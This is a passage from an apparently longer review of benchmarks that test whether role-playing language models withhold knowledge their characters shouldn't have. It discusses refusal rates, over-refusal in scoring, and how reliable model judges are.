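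Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to where the relevant information is. The prompt contains Gandalf's name and profile, so a question about Aunt Petunia visibly clashes with it. The model has to recall the plot to notice that he never used invisibility spells. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate questions it should refuse from ones it should answer. The results suggested that a clash with the prompt shows up far more clearly in this activity than a clash with the plot. They then improved refusal by shifting the internal activity for conflicting questions towards the pattern that usually precedes a refusal.

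The average offers little protection against over-refusal, because it weights the five question types equally and ordinary questions count for only a fifth of it. A model that refused everything and received 2 on the four conflict types and 0 on ordinary questions would average 1.6, ahead of six of the 11 real models. A judge would probably score it lower, because a bare refusal doesn't correct a false premise. None of the tested models behaved this way, and all scored between 1.85 and 1.98 on ordinary questions. If ordinary questions counted for half the average, the model that refused everything would score 1.0 and the weakest real model about 1.47.

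### "The passage doesn't say" and "I wouldn't know"

*RoleMRC*, which has more than 10,000 character profiles, distinguishes two reasons for a character not to answer a question about a text it has just read. The passage may not contain the answer, or the character may be unable to give it. Depending on which of these apply, the character should answer, refuse or make an attempt.

Suppose a model playing Beethoven is given a passage that explains quicksort and asked how the algorithm works. An ordinary reading test would mark a refusal wrong because the passage contains the answer, but the subject is far outside Beethoven's abilities. If the passage is instead about his lessons with Neefe and the question asks for a date it leaves out, Beethoven might remember the date, so the model could reasonably try to answer. A score that only counted refusals would treat these two cases alike.

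In *RAIDEN Benchmark*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had annotators steer conversations so that particular stages test particular abilities, and evaluators look for only one thing in a reply. The dataset has over 40,000 utterances and 135 characters. Two of its categories relate to refusal. "Script-contradictory knowledge" corresponds to false premises, and "role-cognition boundary" concerns the limit of what the character knows.

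Evaluators in RAIDEN compare replies from two models and choose the better one. This makes judgments easier, but if both characters explain quicksort when they should refuse, the clearer explanation might win. A win rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model refuses properly. *RAIDEN-R1* (2025), which trains models on related data, instead has Claude 3.5 mark whether each reply is correct. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) also reports a separate score for each category. Its baseline model, without the paper's training, scored 0.69 on knowledge from the script but only 0.48 on the role-cognition boundary. The average over five categories, 0.57, would have hidden this difference.

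### What a good refusal sounds like

Confusion is a fitting in-character response to questions about another era, another world or the future. Character-LLM trains this response with its protective scenes, and TimeChara's model reply for first-year Harry begins similarly, with "Oh, I don't really know what you're talking about." A character can also repeat details from the question without revealing any knowledge of his own. For example, Harry can say he has never flown a car to school, because the interviewer brought up the car.

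A flat "I cannot answer that" also reveals nothing and contradicts no label about the future, so it would probably score well on knowledge in TimeChara, even though it sounds nothing like Harry. Ahn and colleagues score personality separately, from 1 to 7, which should catch the problem, but good refusals also seem to lower that score. GPT-4o's personality score fell from 6.26 to 6.02 with Narrative-Experts, and Ahn and colleagues suggest that the judge gives higher scores to characters who talk freely, whether or not they should know what they are talking about. Averaging the two scores would let an answer that leaks knowledge regain some of the points it lost.

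A character should correct a question that has a false premise, but not most other kinds of question he can't answer. If a question puts Harry in the wrong house, he should say that he is in Gryffindor, but if it asks about his marriage, "I haven't married Ginny yet" would give away the future. Ahn and colleagues left out questions with false premises about future events because a character can't correct a mistake about an event he doesn't know will happen.

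Explaining a refusal can also reveal knowledge the character shouldn't have. Liu and colleagues want refusals to come with a suitable explanation, and their ideal Gandalf says, "The story of Harry Potter is not part of my world or knowledge." But if Gandalf had never heard of Harry Potter, he wouldn't know that there was a story. *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* rejects "A is beyond my era", and its strict rule would presumably reject this reply as well. The same sentence could therefore earn full marks on one benchmark and none on another. Multiple-choice tests such as CHARM make refusal one of the options, which avoids disputes about wording, but they can't measure how a model would phrase a refusal.

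### Why both rates must be shown

Suppose a benchmark has 70 in-scope and 30 out-of-scope questions. One model refuses everything. Another answers everything and gets 63 in-scope questions right. A selective model gets 60 in-scope questions right and properly refuses 21 of the out-of-scope ones.

| Score | Refuses everything | Answers everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope questions answered correctly | 0% | 90% | 86% |
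| Out-of-scope questions refused | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| All 100 questions pooled | 30% | 63% | 81% |
| Mean of the two rates | 50% | 45% | 78% |

A test that scores only out-of-scope questions gives its top score to a model that refuses everything. Pooling them with in-scope questions fixes this but makes the score depend on the mix. With 30 in-scope and 70 out-of-scope questions and the same rates, the pooled scores would be 70%, 27% and 75%. The model that refuses everything would move from last place to second, five points behind the leader.

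This happens with real benchmarks too. TimeChara pools all question types into one overall score, and its 600-question sample has a different mix of types from the full set. If the sample had the full set's mix, GPT-4 Turbo's score would rise from 62.7% to about 68%, even with the same accuracy on each type.

The mean of the two rates doesn't depend on the mix of questions, but it ranks the model that refuses everything above the one that gets 90% of in-scope questions right. Few people would choose to talk to a model that always refuses. The mean can also hide differences between two good models. A model that answered 49 of the 70 in-scope questions correctly and refused 26 of the other 30 would average 78%, the same as the selective model. It would leak on 4 out-of-scope questions instead of 9, but fail 21 in-scope questions instead of 10. A developer worried about spoilers might prefer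 it and a history teacher might not, but both would need to see the two rates to choose.

Even the two rates don't show whether in-scope failures are refusals or wrong answers. The selective model's over-refusal rate is 14% if all ten of its failures are refusals, which make the character seem forgetful, and zero if all ten are wrong answers, which mean the character is making things up.

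## Does a good score mean the model keeps to what the character knows?

Separate rates for answering and refusing show what a model did, but not why. Suppose someone asks a simulated Shakespeare who taught Beth Harmon, the heroine of the modern television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, to play chess. To refuse for the right reason, the model has to recognize that Shakespeare shouldn't know and hold back the answer, which is Mr. Shaibel, the custodian of her orphanage. A model that refuses only because it has never come across the drama gets the same score.

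*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a paper on forecasting, distinguishes "simulated ignorance", where a model is told to ignore what it knows, from "true ignorance", where it lacks the knowledge. It is easy to mistake one for the other in role-play scores. Tang and colleagues built a memory system that lets GPT-5-mini look up only what a character could know. With this system, the model refused 81% of out-of-scope questions and answered 68% of in-scope ones correctly. When they removed its store of facts, refusals rose to 93%, the highest rate they measured, but correct answers fell to 11%. With ordinary retrieval from the whole novel, the model refused only 10% of out-of-scope questions.

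Every version used the same underlying model, and the one that had the fewest facts available got the best refusal score. Access to facts wasn't the only difference, though, because the memory system also instructs the model to say when its memories don't support an answer.

### CHARM's paired questions

Han and colleagues designed *CHARM* to separate recognition from restraint. Its 40 characters come from five regions: the US and UK, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Half are historical and half contemporary, and each half mixes real and fictional people. The historical characters receive two kinds of question:

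- An awareness question asks whether the character knows of something, such as "Do you know Beth Harmon?" The right answer is always no.
- A compliance question asks for a fact that involves the same thing, such as who taught Harmon chess. It has five options, and the right one is always "I cannot answer that question."

Of the 1,332 compliance questions, 600 are temporal and involve modern things such as smartphones. The other 732 are cross-universe questions about contemporary people, real or fictional, from the character's own region. The model answers each question in a separate run, with no memory of the others. Pairing the answers gives four possible outcomes:

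| | Refuses the compliance question | Answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Says the character doesn't know of the thing | Consistent | Compliance gap |
| Says the character does | Incidental refusal | Recognition failure |

The results for six models, in percent, are:

| Model | Awareness | Compliance | Compliance gap | Recognition failure | Gap, cross-universe | Gap, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
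| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 72.1 | 8.9 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 50.3 | 4.5 | 87.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 33.6 | 2.0 | 55.6 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 52.0 | 10.5 | 60.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 37.4 | 21.5 | 53.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 24.7 | 15.8 | 30.1 | 18.2 |

Every model was more likely to recognize that a character didn't know of something and answer anyway than to miss the character's ignorance. GPT-4o nearly always classed such things as unknown to the character, then answered most of the questions about them.

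The awareness column is not directly comparable with the others. *CHARM* has only 680 awareness questions, 600 of them temporal, because about nine compliance questions share each cross-universe awareness question. This probably explains why Gemma's awareness and recognition failure add up to more than 100%, which would be impossible if both covered the same mix of questions. The compliance gap is a better measure because it compares matched pairs.

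Averaging the scores for the two boundaries also hides a large gap in GPT-5.5's results. Its figures imply that it refused at least 85% of the temporal questions but no more than about 12% of the cross-universe ones. It would therefore score very well on a benchmark that had only temporal questions, such as those about smartphones and Python.

Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. The wording of the question may also matter. "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" is addressed to Shakespeare and obviously doesn't fit his life, while "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" isn't about him and looks like an ordinary quiz question.

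### Did the model hold the fact?

A model that answers an out-of-scope question may know the answer or may be guessing. To find out which, Han and colleagues took the cross-universe questions where the model had recognized the boundary but still chosen the true answer. They asked the model the same question while it played the character from the other universe, so that it had to say, as Beth Harmon, who taught her chess. If it was right again, they counted the case as a "parametric override", meaning that the model knew the fact and failed to suppress it.

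The first column below is calculated from the cross-universe gap rates, and the others are counts from the paper.

| Model | Recognized the boundary but answered | Chose the true answer | Also right as the other character |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 571 | 60 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 643 | 519 | 510 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 407 | 388 | 388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 243 | 212 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 390 | 234 | 189 |
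| Qwen3-8B | 220 | 101 | 51 |

The paper divides the last column by the one before it, which gives 78% for GPT-4o and 98% for GPT-5.5. These figures leave out all the wrong answers, which makes the two models look similar. Of all the cases where the model recognized the boundary and answered anyway, verified overrides make up 95% for Gemini, 79% for GPT-5.5 and 8% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o has the largest overall compliance gap, yet on these questions it usually picked a false answer. It picked the true one about 11% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four answers. The model may have been avoiding the true answer without refusing. Most of its errors here are closer to fabrication than to leaked knowledge, and a developer would need to fix those two problems differently.

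The check also doesn't cover refusals, because Han and colleagues report it only for questions that the model had answered correctly. A refusal could therefore mean that the model held back an answer it knew, or that it didn't know who Harmon's teacher was. A test could separate the two by asking every compliance question again without a role and counting refusals only where the model knew the answer.

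### A forced choice is not a conversation

The multiple-choice format could make a model refuse less often or more often than it would in conversation. The prompt tells the model to choose the answer the character would most likely give, and "I cannot answer that question" doesn't sound like Shakespeare. In conversation, he could ask who this lady is. But listing a refusal as an option also shows the model that refusing is allowed, which a user's ordinary question doesn't do. Han and colleagues acknowledge the format's limits and plan to test open conversation.

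Asking the two questions in separate runs matters even more. When GPT-4o received the awareness question and then the compliance question in one conversation, its compliance on cross-universe questions rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. So GPT-4o can refuse these questions, at least once it has stated the boundary. But the researchers point out that it might refuse merely to avoid contradicting its earlier "no", so they don't attribute the whole improvement to better boundary-keeping. Users seldom begin by asking a character whether he knows of somebody, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

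A test could follow the same "no" with an in-scope question, such as the name of Shakespeare's wife. If he refused to answer that too, the first answer would have made him refuse questions in general. *CHARM* has no in-scope questions for its historical characters, so it can't detect a model that refuses everything. Gemini probably doesn't, since it answered all 388 verification questions correctly when it played the other character.

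### Characters who have died

Open questions produce the same failure, along with replies that no multiple-choice test could record. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. They asked each figure about US presidents, either by number or by year, with the years running from 30 before the figure's death to 30 after it. They expected the figures to answer up to their deaths and decline after that, and measured:

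- the abstention rate, the share of replies that decline or profess ignorance;
- the answer rate, the share that give an explicit answer;
- conditional accuracy, the share of correct answers among replies that don't abstain.

The abstention and answer rates can add up to more than 100% because a reply can do both. When asked about the 46th president, a model playing Marie Curie says she doesn't know, asks her husband, and then reports that it is Joe Biden. A scorer that looked only for "I don't know" would count this as a proper refusal. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 18.7% of the questions about events after the character's death, but answered 93.8% of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained on 9.6%, and the other two models, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-nano, on less than 3%.

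These rates are low partly because the basic prompt did not instruct the models to hold back, only to play the role and output just the answer. Bai and colleagues say that the desirable behavior is an open question, since some users may want Marilyn Monroe to discuss current politics. A model that always answers could be playing the role as those users want.

Role-play also seems to make it harder for a model to tell where the character's knowledge ends. Llama gave the right year of death about 91% of the time when asked about a person, but only 84% when playing that person. The rate at which Llama and Claude abstained rose gradually around the year of death instead of jumping at it. *CHARM* would mostly miss this failure of recognition because its questions are far outside the character's time, such as asking Shakespeare about smartphones. In *TimeChara*, Ahn and colleagues found that models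 had a similar weakness with events just ahead in a character's story.

Bai and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that gave the character's year of death and told the model to compare it with the year in the question. Llama's abstention rate on questions about years after the death rose by about 75 percentage points. However, its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell by 6.5 points, on top of the 8 points it had already lost by playing a role.

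### Scenes that differ by one secret

*CHARM* and *Concept Incongruence* both use facts from the model's training, so a tester has to check separately whether the model holds them. Zhang avoids this by putting the secret in the prompt.

In the main experiment, a video-game character is present while somebody says where an object is. The model receives a description of the character and a structured record of the scene, including the words spoken. The speech is either in a language the character doesn't know or in English that the record marks as inaudible. A companion who missed the speech then asks about it.

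Each scene has two versions that differ only in the hidden fact. In a pair from a later experiment, Alex says in version A that the glove is in the church, and in version B that the broom is in the stairwell. According to the record in both versions, the character, Mira Sen, can't hear him. Qwen3.5-9B, playing Mira, reported the glove in version A and the broom in version B, which it is unlikely to have done by guessing.

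The score for each reply is

D = I(target) − I(foil)

I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place hidden in its own version, and 0 otherwise. I(foil) is the same for the twin's object or place. D is I(target) − I(foil), and net use is the average of D in percentage points. If 70 of 100 replies name their own version's secret and 5 name the twin's, net use is 65 points. A character who always suggests looking in the church scores +1 in version A and −1 in version B, so lucky guesses cancel out. Because net use is an average over many replies, it doesn't show which of them leaked.

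A program, rather than a judge model, marks each reply by searching it for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms. Human annotators, who saw only the reply and the two possible secrets, agreed with the program on 773 of 782 replies. Some disagreements were about phrases like "the lot" for a parking lot. This reliability depends on the small vocabulary, so the program couldn't mark an interview about Beethoven's childhood.

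### What the twin scenes found

Across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, net use was 66.7 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72.2 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Two further checks help to explain why:

- Asked to translate the foreign sentences, every model got both hidden details right at least 85% of the time in each language, so the models had the facts.
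- Asked out of character whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87% of scenes. Net use in the scenes that models read correctly was 68.4 points, so recognizing the boundary hardly helped.

Some leaks of unheard speech reflect a failure to recognize that the character couldn't hear it. Phi-4 gave the correct answer, that the character couldn't hear, in only 34% of scenes, and Nemotron-3-Nano in only 54%. But other replies show that the character can't hear and still leak what was said. In one, the character insists that she can't understand a word, yet mentions an envelope and a parking lot.

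Zhang suggests the models learned this from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things the characters don't notice. When Zhang asked the models to write the character's line as the scene's author, they leaked nearly as much as in role-play (76 and 81 points, compared with 82 and 87 on the same questions). This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Zhang didn't examine the training data or the models' internal activity.

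Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked. In the main conditions, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. They also relayed the speech in about 99% of the control scenes, where the character could hear and understand it, so they weren't refusing everything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 points when the record listed only the character's languages, but this fell to 3 with more reasoning. More reasoning helped most of the open-weight models much less.

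A model that keeps to what the character knows in one prompt format may not do so in another. Gemma-4-31B's net use of unheard speech was 0 with a minimal prompt, but rose to about 62 points when only the layout of the scene record changed. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 9 to 68 when only the character description changed. Both effects appeared again in 96 new scenes. When Zhang changed four features of the prompt together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. All of these models would have passed a test that used only the first format.

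### Denying knowledge and using it anyway

A model can act on knowledge its character shouldn't have without stating it. In a game, for example, a guard might say he heard nothing but give the secret away by walking straight to the hidden mirror. Zhang tested four of the open-weight models by having characters choose between two places to search. Changing a secret that the character couldn't perceive made the character 49 to 63 points more likely to choose the place that matched it.

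In surveys with simulated respondents, a model's knowledge can subtly affect a persona's ratings even when the persona denies having that knowledge. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told personas that they had never heard of a particular product, ingredient or organization. Two models were asked whether they knew the items, and neither claimed to in any of 96 questions. The researchers then had five models rate real items and invented ones with similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". Real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a seven-point scale.

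That could partly be because real names sound better, and there was no human comparison group to rule this out. But this explanation fits the household chemicals less well. Real chemicals with a good record scored 0.29 points above their invented twins, while real ones with a bad record scored 0.57 points below theirs. A general preference for real names would have raised both. Lee and colleagues warn that the invented names may still sound slightly good or bad, but the pattern suggests that what the models knew about the chemicals affected the ratings, even though a refusal test would have given these personas a perfect score.

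### Does a famous name help?

When a character is famous, a model has more information to recall and also more to hold back. *PsyMem* (2025) reports that role-playing models do better with famous characters and much worse with ordinary ones who depend on supplied memories. Song and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. An account of how a character had developed helped all six of their models more with supporting characters than with central ones, by 0.3 to 2.2 points, presumably because the models already had more information about the central ones.

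Peng and Chen tested the effect of fame by replacing the character's name with a placeholder throughout the CharacterEval prompts. They put the name back before CharacterRM scored the replies, so only the role-playing model worked without it. The table shows the three knowledge scores with and without the name, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is better.

| Model | Exposure | Accuracy | Hallucination |
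|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.667 → 2.656 | 3.187 → 3.178 | 3.286 → 3.250 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.037 → 2.097 | 3.013 → 3.029 | 3.030 → 3.046 |
| GPT-4o | 2.509 → 2.461 | 3.029 → 2.986 | 3.021 → 2.969 |

Peng and Chen conclude that hiding names lowers role-play scores. Most of the 12 CharacterEval scores did fall, but the knowledge scores fell only slightly for two models and rose slightly for Llama, and none of these drops was statistically significant. The clearest drop was in how well GPT-4o's actions suited the character, from 2.839 to 2.607.

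This doesn't show that fame has little effect on knowledge, because the prompt still contained the character's profile and the names of other characters. In an example from Peng and Chen's second benchmark, RoleAgentBench, Professor McGonagall asks an unnamed pupil about a flying lesson and Harry Potter's place in the Quidditch team. The model hadn't been told that it was playing Draco Malfoy, but it mentioned Neville Longbottom's Remembrall and the roof. Peng and Chen acknowledge that a model can work out who the character is from such clues. CharacterRM also judges accuracy poorly, so its scores could have hidden a real loss.

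Replies written with the character's name visible also won more often on RoleAgentBench, but its judge was instructed to favor replies that showed more knowledge of the character, "the richer, the better". Neither benchmark measured whether hiding the name made the models better at withholding knowledge. Hiding it might help, since a model that hasn't been told it is playing a first-year Harry Potter may be less likely to mention Ginny.

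*CHARM* provides weak evidence of this effect. Averaged over the six models, the compliance gap was above 55% for the Spanish characters and below 40% for the Korean ones. Han and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble suppressing what they know well. But "I cannot answer that question" is also the honest answer for a model that has no information about the Korean celebrity. The regional differences varied widely between models, and the researchers treat them as broad tendencies.

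### Taking the fact away

The surest way to stop a leak is to keep the fact from the model. Zhang tried this with a "character view", which replaces each event the character can't perceive with what the character could observe, such as Alex appearing to put something away. Over four kinds of secret, this cut the open-weight models' average net use from 60.7 points to zero, and they passed on permitted facts as often as before. The method needs an accurate record of who can perceive what, which a game may well have. But the perfect score is a result for the whole system, and it doesn't measure whether the model would hold back a secret it had been given.

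Neither filtering the prompt nor adding an instruction can remove what a model learned in training. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably work, especially when later events are linked to the question only by cause and effect. Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on old texts. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. If this model played Beethoven, it would have no knowledge of Python to withhold.

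A Beethoven played by TypewriterLM would also be less capable. The model answered 43% of the questions on an easy science test correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. Old texts can contain later facts too, because libraries and editors add modern notes to them. Luo and colleagues point out that Talkie, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the US president in 1936. TypewriterLM's cutoff is 86 years after Beethoven's death, so it would still have to avoid mentioning anything from those years, including the telephone and all of Wagner's operas.

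## Can one judge model be trusted with these scores?

A developer can keep later facts from a model that plays Beethoven, but not from a model that judges him. The judge needs to know Beethoven's life and what came after it, or it can't tell that Python is out of place. Suppose the character says that his friend Karl Amenda taught him the violin and viola. To mark this reply, a judge has to:

1. Know the source work, which here is the record of who taught Beethoven.
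2. Work out what the character could know. Beethoven would certainly remember his own teachers.
3. Find the claims in the reply, including any made in passing.
4. Notice which claims are wrong. Amenda was a violinist and a real friend of Beethoven's, but a relative named Franz Rovantini gave those lessons.

A judge that fails at any of these steps still returns a score. In Character-LLM, GPT-3.5 had to do all four steps in a single prompt, in addition to its other roles.

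### Noticing a planted error

The Amenda example comes from RoleKE-Bench, the test in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*. It covers Character-LLM's nine characters and checks whether a model playing one of them notices a false claim about the character's life. The researchers built it as follows:

1. GPT-4o turned the characters' Wikipedia articles into short first-person memories.
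2. It rewrote each memory twice, adding one error each time. A plausible error stays within the character's world, such as replacing Rovantini with Amenda. An out-of-scope error adds something the character couldn't know, such as making Martin Luther King Jr. the son of Guido van Rossum, who created Python.
3. It turned each false memory into a leading question, such as whether Beethoven remembers his lessons with Amenda.
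4. Three graduate students checked the memories and the errors, and the researchers kept only what all three accepted.

The test had 495 questions with a plausible error and 495 with an out-of-scope error. To pass a question of the first kind, the character had to correct the error and give the true memory, while the second kind required it to show confusion or curiosity.

The highest pass rate for either kind of error was 65%, by Llama 3 70B on out-of-scope errors, but the same model passed only 33% of the questions with plausible errors. The paper gives the typical gap between the two as about 15 points in one place and 20 in another. The 17 models that don't use extended reasoning passed an average of about 30% for plausible errors and 48% for out-of-scope ones.

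A model can notice the error and still fail. Llama 3 8B, playing King, denied being van Rossum's son and correctly named King's father, but it failed because it didn't seem puzzled by a name King had never heard. Under the rule for plausible errors, a model playing Beethoven also fails if it doubts the claim about Amenda but can't name Rovantini.

To explain why models miss plausible errors, the researchers recorded Llama 3 8B's internal activity as it finished reading true and false versions of the questions. When they plotted this activity in two dimensions, the questions with plausible errors largely overlapped with the true ones, while those with out-of-scope errors were separate. The researchers suggest that the model responds to the overall sense of a question, which one wrong name barely changes. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small model and such plots can distort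 distances. The prompt also encouraged agreement by telling the model it must have all the character's knowledge.

The remedies that the researchers tried are more informative. This table shows how often Llama 3 8B passed:

| What the model received | Plausible errors | Out-of-scope errors |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 27% | 58% |
| An instruction to think step by step | 28% | 60% |
| Four example answers | 28% | 79% |
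| Passages from the Wikipedia article | 49% | 66% |
| Passages and example answers | 53% | 89% |
| S²RD, the researchers' method | 65% | 91% |

S²RD has the model recall related facts, look them up in the article and write down its doubts before it answers. Example answers show a model how to react to a strange name, but not who taught Beethoven the viola. Retrieved passages can supply that fact if the search finds the right one. In one reply written with retrieved passages, Beethoven said he had studied the violin with Ignaz Schuppanzigh, which is true of his time in Vienna but leaves the claim about Amenda uncorrected.

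These results all come from models playing a character. A judge might do better because it doesn't have to stay in role and its prompt tells it to look for mistakes. DeepSeek-V2 did both jobs in this study. It passed only 33% of the questions containing plausible errors when it played a character. When it judged whether other replies had corrected the error, it was given the true memory, and its verdicts matched human ones almost every time in a sample of 200. The two tasks differ in other ways, but this suggests that a model can be a very reliable judge when it is given the relevant fact, even if it is unreliable from memory.

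DeepSeek-V2 could also find the errors easily, because each question contained only one and the true memory exposed it. A judge reading a long answer about Beethoven's childhood has to find the doubtful claims itself.

The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably pass more often, but that doesn't make the scores already given by older judges more reliable. GPT-3.5 judged Character-LLM's replies. On questions about the same nine characters, a later version of GPT-3.5 passed only 24% of those with plausible errors and 25% of those with out-of-scope errors.

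### Recognizing the character

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, tested the more basic ability to tell who is speaking. They argue that a judge without this ability can't assess how well a model plays a character. Most of their items contain two lines of dialogue from a novel or a script. The judge sees who speaks the first line and divides its confidence among four possible speakers of the second. Each candidate comes with a profile, and the wrong candidates' profiles are similar to the right one's.

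In one item, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, and the other character replies that Harry is getting obsessed with Malfoy. Harry is clearly talking to Ron, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the one who replied and Ron only 10%, because the reply sounded too measured for Ron. In another item, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 85% confident that Ron had spoken a line about "Mr. Weasley", Ron's own father. A judge that gives voice more weight than facts might also accept a fabrication because it sounds like the character.

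Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall accuracy, 68.8%, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4o and 33.4% for GPT-3.5. Random guessing would get about 25%. Human participants averaged 90.8%, 22 points above Gemini, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The 20 participants, all undergraduates or PhD students, answered only 50 items, chosen from those that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently answered wrongly, although it scored 65% on the full test.

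The human result shows that people can solve items on which a strong model is confidently wrong, but not how they would do on the full test. The sample included only three items from Chinese scripts, and participants averaged 60% on them. Gemini also scored 60% on the full set of Chinese items, but three questions are far too few to conclude that people and Gemini are equally good.

*PersonaEval*'s selection of items also lowers the models' scores. The researchers discarded every example for which Qwen-max, an Alibaba model, assigned the right answer a probability above 50%. This and the removal of very short lines cut the pool from over 110,000 examples to 28,565. A model that scores 69% on these could still identify most of the speakers in the original pool. Two lines are also much less context than a judge normally has.

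Gemini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had the right answer among their top two choices 90% to 93% of the time. This shows that they had usually narrowed the four options down well, but the paper is generous in calling it near-perfect, because two random choices would include the right answer half the time.

Some answers marked wrong may have been right. In an item from *A Storm of Swords*, the speaker jokes about the people he met at Castle Black. According to the paper's own analysis, only Tyrion Lannister fits, but the answer key lists his father, Tywin. The paper discusses only five items in detail, so the full set could easily contain more errors like this.

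In ordinary scoring, the prompt names the character being marked, so a model that does badly on *PersonaEval* might still be able to check whether Neefe taught Beethoven. The comparisons between models are more useful for choosing a judge. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 54%, while Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size but has no reasoning training, scored 38%. Training a model to play characters evidently doesn't make it good at checking them. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro scored 45% on the novels, but a version fine-tuned for role-play scored 39%. Role-play models also did poorly on RoleKE-Bench, where CharacterGLM passed 17% of the questions with plausible errors.

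### Judges trained on human ratings

Zhou and colleagues trained a judge model, CharacterJudge, for *CHARACTERBENCH*. It judges each reply ten times, and the most common verdict becomes the score. This table shows its correlation with human ratings on the two knowledge scores, alongside the best result from any of the general-purpose judges they tried (GPT models and GLM-4). Boundary consistency measures whether a reply respects the limits of the character's knowledge.

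| Score | CharacterJudge, Chinese | CharacterJudge, English | Best general-purpose judge, Chinese | Best general-purpose judge, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact accuracy | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Boundary consistency | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Squaring these correlations shows that CharacterJudge accounts for 85% of the variation in the Chinese ratings of fact accuracy, but only 50% for boundary consistency. Fact accuracy is probably easier to judge because the target is the fact itself, so the judge only has to compare it with the reply. For boundary consistency, the target may be that the character lives in 17th-century England, and the judge has to infer that he wouldn't know about computers. Withholding the target lowered the correlation for boundary consistency to 0.56 in Chinese and 0.61 in English, a much smaller drop than for fact accuracy.

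CharacterJudge also works for characters outside its training data. Its correlations for boundary consistency were higher for new characters (0.74 and 0.71) than for familiar ones (0.67 and 0.59). Tu and colleagues' data split didn't allow this check for CharacterRM. However, the test replies came from the same seven models as the training replies, and the English ones are GPT-4o's translations from Chinese. CharacterJudge could be less accurate on replies from a newer model with a different style.

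CharacterRM did much worse in a later comparison. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gave judges pairs of replies to the same conversation and checked whether each judge gave the higher score to the reply that people preferred. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of three judges got right, where guessing would get 50%. RoleRM is the researchers' own reward model.

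| Quality | What it covers | CharacterRM | GPT-5 | RoleRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Introducing and developing a story | 59.3 | 69.4 | 90.7 |
| Multi-turn coherence | Remembering the conversation and not contradicting it | 65.1 | 66.7 | 82.5 |
| Role consistency | Keeping to the character's identity, tone, behavior and worldview | 56.3 | 66.2 | 80.3 |
| Instruction following | Carrying out requests, or refusing them in character | 72.0 | 82.0 | 94.0 |
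| Scene transition | Moving smoothly between times and places | 66.7 | 65.9 | 90.9 |
| Safety | Avoiding harmful content | 52.5 | 60.2 | 91.5 |
| Attractiveness | Keeping the user interested | 55.9 | 62.5 | 88.2 |
| Average | | 61.1 | 67.6 | 88.3 |

None of these qualities is knowledge, though role consistency is the closest. CharacterRM scored only 56.3% on it, but the published percentages fit a set of just 71 pairs, of which CharacterRM got 40 right. The 95% interval runs from about 45% to 68%, which is too wide to distinguish CharacterRM from either random guessing or GPT-5. CharacterRM was also trained to score one named quality at a time in Chinese dialogue, while this test includes English data.

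GPT-5's mistakes are more surprising because the pairs should have been fairly easy. Ding and colleagues kept a pair only if one reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. After they also made the writing styles more alike, their annotators disagreed on 2.8% of pairs, so human disagreement can't explain why GPT-5 got a third of them wrong. RoleRM did far better, but it was trained on human rankings based on the same qualities, which gives it an advantage on this test.

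### Agreement with people

A recent study gives more reason to trust a single judge. In *From Facts to Insights*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well role-playing models use memories of long conversations. GPT-5.1 scored the replies from 1 to 5 on information richness, logical quality, character consistency and conversational attractiveness. On a sample of 200 questions, its scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other.

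As in CharacterEval, randomness in the human ratings limits the correlation that even a perfect judge could reach. The limit is:

maximum correlation = √(reliability of the human ratings)

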